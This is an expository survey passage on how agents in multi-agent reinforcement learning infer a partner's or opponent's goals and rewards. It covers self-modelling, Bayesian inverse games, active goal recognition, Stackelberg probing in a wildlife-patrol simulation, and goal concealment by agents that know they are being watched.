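Bayes' rule can still be used when the observer, B, influences the behaviour of A, the player whose goals B is inferring. B knows its own actions, and its probability of choosing them doesn't depend on A's goals, so that factor cancels out of the posterior. Predicting A's actions under each goal is difficult because A's policy depends on what A expects B to do, and A revises that expectation whenever B acts.

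### Using one's own policy as a model of the other player

An early approach was for an agent to imagine itself in the other's position. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this Self Other-Modeling (SOM). They studied two-player Markov games in which both players see the whole state but neither knows the other's goal, and they can't communicate. Each agent has one neural network, which takes the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other's goal, and returns a probability for each action. During play, the agent does the following:

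1. Choose an action with the network, using the current guess.
2. Observe the other player's action.
3. Run the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped, so that the guess now serves as the acting player's own goal.
4. Keep the network fixed and adjust the guess in small steps, usually ten, to make the observed action more probable. Then return to step 1.

This resembles scoring candidate goals with a goal-conditioned policy, except that the agent moves its guess in the direction that improves the fit instead of trying every candidate. The agent acts on its single best guess and ignores how uncertain that guess is. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the network only at the end of each episode.

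Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM on three small grid games. They compared it with an agent that had no model of the other player, two agents that learned to predict the other player's next action, and an agent that was given the other player's true goal.

In the coin game, two partners, each with their own colour, have ten steps each to collect coins in three colours. Their shared reward is the square of the number of coins collected in the first partner's colour, plus the square for the second partner's colour, minus the square for the third colour. SOM agents collected clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour. The agents without explicit goal inference collected equal numbers of both. Two of these agents could predict the partner's next action about half the time, but this didn't help them work out which colour the partner wanted.

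In the competitive recipe game, each player needs three items for its recipe, and there are only enough items for one player to finish. SOM agents won about 75–80% of games against the agents without goal inference, which won about 15–20%. SOM agents lost by a large margin to the agent that knew its opponent's recipe.

In the door game, a player can reach its goal only while its partner stands on the switch for the right door. Both players get the same reward when either succeeds. SOM had the highest success rate among the agents that weren't told the other player's goal, but its lead was smaller here.

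Across the three games, the agents inferred the correct goal and kept that inference until the end in about 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, four fifths of these correct inferences came within the first five steps. Correct inferences took longer in the door game, where a late inference is less useful because the partner is already waiting at a closed door.

The door game also shows a limit of the method. An agent that has only walked to goals doesn't know how someone standing on switches behaves, so it must learn both roles before it can recognise either in its partner. More generally, an agent using SOM misreads anyone who pursues the same goals differently. Suppose B wants to reach the far side but is cautious, and waits a step even when the doorway is clear. A, who is not cautious, would wait there with probability 0.12 if it wanted the far side and 0.88 if it wanted to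 stay at the doorway. Each time B waits, A therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong goal by about 7.

Step 3 introduces a less obvious error. When the agent swaps the goals, it enters its own true goal as the other player's guess. This assumes that the other player already knows what the agent wants, which is usually false at the start of a game. If a partner in the coin game picks up the wrong coins because it hasn't yet identified the agent's colour, the agent may misjudge the partner's colour.

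### Agents that model their partners without being told to

SOM has goal inference built in. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) investigated whether agents would learn to model their partners without any such mechanism. They used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. Their agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and they rewarded it only for progress in making soup.

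The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and how quickly they could serve. The agent couldn't see these speeds directly, but it could decide at any moment which of the two tasks its partner should do. After training, it played with partners that had new combinations of speeds. It delivered more soup than either an agent without memory or an agent trained with only one partner. It also tended to give partners the task they were faster at.

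Mon-Williams and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, using 46 partners in five kitchens. At the start of an episode, the classifiers did no better than ones trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the agent worked with its partner. They were most accurate for the agent that had trained with varied partners and controlled their tasks. The memory of an agent that had trained with varied partners but didn't control their tasks contained much less information about the partner, even less than that of an agent trained with only one partner.

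Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model a partner when they can use the information. Agents that controlled the tasks may also have had better evidence, because they could switch a partner between two tasks and see how fast it was at each. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

The agent could also adapt during an episode. When the researchers replaced a partner halfway through with one who had the opposite strengths, soup production recovered, and the agent assigned the new partner mostly to the other task. In another experiment, agents that could perceive only their own square and what they were holding still delivered 9.43 soups per episode after training with varied partners, compared with 5.8 after training with one partner and 1.08 without memory.

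All of this concerns partners' abilities, not their goals. Every cook had the same goal, so the agents had no reason to learn to represent a partner's goal.

### Deciding whether to cooperate at all

A partner's goals matter more when they may differ from the observer's own. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies agents that must decide whether to work with a teammate or alone. In one of its games, two agents move around a grid with a reward tile in each corner. A corner tile gives a reward only if both agents go there, and that reward may be worth 1 to one agent and nothing to the other. A tile in the centre gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone.

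An agent in this game doesn't need to be sure of its teammate's goal. If we ignore walking time, it should head for a corner worth 1 if the teammate has more than a 20% chance of joining it there, and otherwise go to the centre.

Their method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from pursuing it. It first learns how to pursue each kind of goal from recordings of other agents, without goal labels, and then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the goals. A variant called GRILL-M also learns to predict the teammate's actions, and uses what it learns to help choose a goal. Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared both with three other methods, in 20 training runs each.

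In the corner game, when the two agents had no corner in common, the agent sometimes went to a corner anyway under every method and waited for a teammate that had no reason to come. A standard reinforcement-learning agent chose the centre less than 30% of the time. GRILL did better, but it still sometimes made the same mistake.

In the second game, agents collect three kinds of fruit, and some pieces take two agents to pick up. More than 90% of GRILL's attempts were at fruit that it wanted and could get, either alone or with a teammate who also wanted it. But it missed opportunities to cooperate slightly more often than the three other methods did. Its higher score therefore came mainly from avoiding attempts at fruit that it couldn't get or didn't want.

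The agents also received a noisy signal of the teammate's goals, and varying the noise shows how much modelling the teammate helps. In the fruit game, with the usual small amount of noise, GRILL-M earned only 5.5% more than GRILL. It earned 95.2% more with the most noise and 142.6% more with no signal. Predicting the teammate's actions helped mainly when the teammate's goals weren't already visible.

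### Acting on a distribution of possible goals

A player who acts on its single best guess, as SOM does, can make serious mistakes. Suppose A and B meet at a doorway. A gets 2 for going through alone, 1 for letting B through, and 0 if both wait, but loses 10 if they collide. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is patient and will wait, and a 20% chance that B is in a hurry and will go.

If A acts on its best guess, that B is patient, it will go. Going has an expected value of $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 10 = -0.4$, while waiting has an expected value of $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. A should therefore wait, even though B is probably patient. Going is better only if the chance that B is in a hurry is below about 15%.

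In a Bayesian inverse game, the player therefore keeps a probability $b(\theta)$ for every candidate objective $\theta$ that B may have, and updates it by inverse planning after each of B's actions. It can then choose the action with the highest average value,

$$\max_{a_A} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, \bar{Q}_A(s, a_A; \theta).$$

Unlike an outside observer, a player has to act before it has finished inferring the other agents' goals, so it may have to solve a new game for every candidate goal at every step.

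However, the formula treats the present uncertainty as fixed and ignores the value of reducing it. If A could first find out whether B is in a hurry, it would go in one case and wait in the other, for an expected value of $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$. The information is worth up to 1.6 to A, much more than the expected value of any action A can take without it. A might get this information by edging forward and watching whether B slows down.

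### Choosing where to look

The simplest way for an observer to seek information is to move to a better vantage point. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) studied an observer whose only task is to identify another agent's destination. The observer moves around a grid and sees only a small area in front of it, so it often doesn't know where the other agent is.

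It therefore keeps a joint probability $j_t(s, g)$ for the other agent's position $s$ and goal $g$. After each step, it first works out where an agent with each goal would probably have moved, and then updates on what it sees from its own position $u_t$:

$$j_t(s, g) \propto P(o_t \mid s, u_t) \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', g)\, j_{t-1}(s', g).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, which may be that nobody is in view. Seeing nobody is still evidence, because if someone heading for the library would have passed the observer by now, their absence makes the library a less likely goal.

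The observer chooses where to go by looking for positions that will concentrate its probabilities for the goals, $b(g)$. It measures concentration by $\sum_g b(g)^2$, which is 0.5 for two equally likely goals and 1 for certainty. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the observer can watch either a path that leads to both or a side path. An agent heading for the first goal takes the side path with probability 0.8, and one heading for the second takes it with probability 0.1. Watching the side path raises the sum to 0.75 on average, while watching the shared path leaves it at 0.5.

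Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks in each of six settings, with three possible destinations per task. The agents had private route preferences, so they didn't always take the shortest route. The table shows how often the observer ended with more than 50% confidence in the true goal, in the four settings with the shortest and longest starting distances.

| Observer | Small grid, near | Small grid, far | Large grid, near | Large grid, far |
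|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the agent, then follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Heads for the agent's most likely position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans ahead for informative views | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The first two observers used a simpler inference method that ignores empty views. When Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to the same observations, the joint update did better in every setting. Planning ahead was less successful. On large grids, the planner looked only about four steps ahead on average, so it often found no informative view within reach when the other agent was far away. Heading for the other agent's most likely position worked better, though this rule is specific to the task.

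This observer can choose what it sees, as a player can, but unlike a player it can't influence how the other agent acts. The other agent is assumed not to know about the observer and to act the same way it would without it.

### Choosing what the other player has to respond to

Bergerault and colleagues study Stackelberg games, in which the observer is the leader and the other player, the follower, knows the leader's policy and responds to it. The leader knows its own reward and wants to infer the follower's only well enough to choose a good policy. The measure of success is therefore how much the leader loses by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one.

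Their lemma that a fixed leader policy may never reveal enough rests on a small example, which we can restate using the canteen. Suppose B now runs the canteen and wants A to eat there as often as possible, but doesn't know whether A likes or dislikes B's company. If A likes it, then when B is there, the canteen is worth 0.5 more to A than eating at home, and when B is away, it is worth 0.5 less. If A dislikes it, these values are reversed.

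If B is at the canteen on half of the days, the canteen and home are worth the same to A on average, whether A likes or dislikes B's company. A therefore comes on half of the days either way, and B can't learn which is true, however long it watches. But B's best policy depends entirely on which is true. With $\lambda = 2$, if B is there every day, A will come on 73% of days if it likes B's company and on 27% if it dislikes it. If B stays away, the percentages are reversed.

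Bergerault and colleagues show that a similar pair of followers exists for any policy the leader might stick to. No method that sees responses to this one policy can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the leader's loss will be at most

$$c = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda}} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

For $\lambda = 2$ this is about 0.13, or 13 percentage points of A's visits. This is the ambiguity that comes from averaging over what others do, but here it makes the leader worse off, and the leader can remove it by trying another policy.

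Their algorithm chooses which policies to try. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that the leader knows $\lambda$. It measures how informative a leader policy $\mu$ is with the Fisher information,

$$I_{\mu}(\omega) = \lambda^2\, \mathrm{Cov}_b\left[\psi_{\mu}(b)\right],$$

where $\omega$ is the list of weights and $\psi_\mu(b)$ gives the features of the follower's action $b$, averaged over the leader's actions. The covariance is over the follower's choices. A policy is therefore informative if it gives the follower options that differ in their features, and if the follower isn't almost certain to pick one of them. The algorithm has four steps:

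1. Warm up with a fixed schedule of leader actions, calculated in advance to reveal something about every weight that can affect the follower's choices.
2. Estimate the weights that make the responses so far most probable.
3. Choose the policy with the largest value of $\mathrm{Trace}(G^{-1} I_\mu)$, where $G$ is the total information collected so far. This favours policies that are informative about whatever is still uncertain.
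4. Observe one response and return to step 2.

After $K$ rounds, the leader's loss is at most of the order $K^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a better rate in every game. Their guarantee grows in proportion to the number of features, $d$, while their lower bound grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The paper also states a guarantee with $\sqrt{d}$ for the average loss, but the standard argument it cites seems to leave a factor of $d$.

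The warm-up may also be long, because the length needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with how sharply the follower distinguishes between actions. The more sharply it does so, the more rarely it makes informative mistakes. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but without the guarantee.

The algorithm was tested in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers choose among 23 patrol routes, and a poacher who knows how often they use each route picks one of 23 places. A place is worth more to the poacher if it has more animals, and a patrol that covers it fully removes two thirds of that value. The rangers have to learn how much weight the poacher gives to animals and to patrols from up to 1,600 of the poacher's choices.

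Over 50 runs, the algorithm did about as well as or better than five alternatives, including some that had the advantage of observing a poacher already facing an optimal patrol. Probing helped most clearly when the rangers' priorities later changed, for example to protecting particular areas, and they had to plan new patrols using the rewards they had learned. On the original task, a method that used only one well-chosen patrol policy did almost as well.

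That is not surprising, because the test doesn't have the problem the lemma describes. With unlimited data, responses to a single patrol policy would usually be enough to find the three weights, since choices among 23 places give 22 log-ratios. The test therefore shows that probing makes better use of limited data, but not that it resolves a true ambiguity. The poacher was also simulated and fitted the assumed model exactly.

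These results cover only one-shot games that the players repeat. In a Markov game, the leader would also have to steer play towards states in which the follower's choices are informative, and Bergerault and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Learning the other's reward while playing a Markov game

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses Markov games in which a learner plays with an expert without knowing the expert's reward. The two rewards can be related in any way. For example, a car and a pedestrian at a junction share the goal of avoiding a collision but have different destinations.

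Their method solves two problems, one inside the other. In the inner problem, the learner plays some episodes with the expert and looks for the expert reward, with parameters $\theta_e$, that makes the recorded actions most probable. In the outer problem, it adjusts its own behaviour to earn more of its real reward $r_l$:

$$\max_{\theta_l} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_l(s^t, a^t)\right] \quad \text{with the agents following } \pi_{\theta_l,\, \theta_e^*(\theta_l)}.$$

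Here $\theta_e^*(\theta_l)$ is the solution of the inner problem, and $\pi$ is the joint policy for a game with these two rewards. Changing $\theta_l$ changes the learner's behaviour, which changes the expert's behaviour and so the data for the next estimate. Computing an exact gradient through all these effects takes time that grows with the square of the episode length. Mao and colleagues approximate the gradient by nudging all the parameters at once in a random direction, so the computation time grows only linearly. They prove that the method converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of outer rounds. In four experiments, they report results comparable to those of methods that have more information.

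The rate measures how fast the optimisation converges, whereas the similar-looking rate in Bergerault and colleagues' Stackelberg result bounds how much the leader loses by not knowing the follower's true reward.

Although the learner already knows its own reward, Mao and colleagues give it parameters $\theta_l$ for that reward so that the joint policy always belongs to some Markov game. But the outer problem doesn't require $\theta_l$ to match the learner's real reward, and the learner may earn more with a false one. At the doorway, an agent that behaves as if it doesn't mind collisions can make the other give way, and so collect 2 instead of 1. An observer who inferred that agent's reward from its behaviour would wrongly conclude that it doesn't mind collisions.

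### Agents who know they are being watched

The likelihood models so far assume that an agent chooses actions for what they achieve. An agent who knows that someone is inferring its goal may also choose them for what they suggest. We can represent this by adding a term to the softmax formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\left(\lambda \left[Q_g(s, a) + \kappa \ln P_{\text{obs}}(g \mid s, a)\right]\right).$$

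$P_{\text{obs}}(g \mid s, a)$ is the probability that an observer would assign to the agent's true goal after seeing the action. If $\kappa$ is positive, the agent wants the observer to recognise its goal, like the robot in the animations that pushed the cheese onto its tile and stepped back. If $\kappa$ is negative, the agent wants to hide its goal. When $\kappa$ is zero, the formula reduces to the usual one.

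Suppose B is crossing a hall towards a door on the left or one on the right. Both are far away, so walking straight ahead is the best first step for either. If B wants the left door, walking straight is worth 10, veering left 9.5 and veering right 8. If B wants the right door, the values for veering left and right are swapped. Let $\lambda = 2$, and let $P_{\text{obs}}$ come from an observer who starts with even odds on the two doors and assumes B is only trying to reach its door. The table shows what B does if it wants the left door.

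| B's attitude to the observer | Straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent ($\kappa = 0$) | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Wants to be understood ($\kappa = 1$) | 0.43 | 0.57 | under 0.001 |
| Wants to hide its goal ($\kappa = -1$) | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.65 |

If B veers left, an observer who assumes B is indifferent to being understood gets odds of 20 to 1 that B wants the left door. If B wants to be understood, the same step raises the odds to about 8,000 to 1. If B wants to hide its goal, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the *right* door. An observer who considers all three attitudes equally likely gets odds of only 1.3 to 1 in favour of the left door.

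The observer therefore has to infer B's attitude and goal together, just as it had to jointly infer whether A was helping and what B wanted. Knowing the relationship between the players helps, because a teammate usually has a reason to make its goal clear and an opponent has a reason to hide it. The same movement can thus mean different things in the coin game and the recipe game.

An observer who knows that B is hiding its goal can't simply reverse the conclusion. If B expects this, veering right no longer misleads the observer, so B has a reason to change again. B can escape this regress by walking straight whichever door it wants. The likelihoods are then equal, and the observer learns nothing until B is so close to the doors that it has to turn.

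Probing has the same weakness. Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower responds only to the leader's current policy and doesn't consider what the leader will learn. A poacher who knows that the rangers are learning could avoid the places with the most elephants for a while. The algorithm would infer that the poacher doesn't value those places much, and rangers who planned with the inferred reward might leave them less protected. Whether the poacher benefits depends on how much poaching they give up while staying away, and on how long the rangers take to revise their estimate once the poacher returns.
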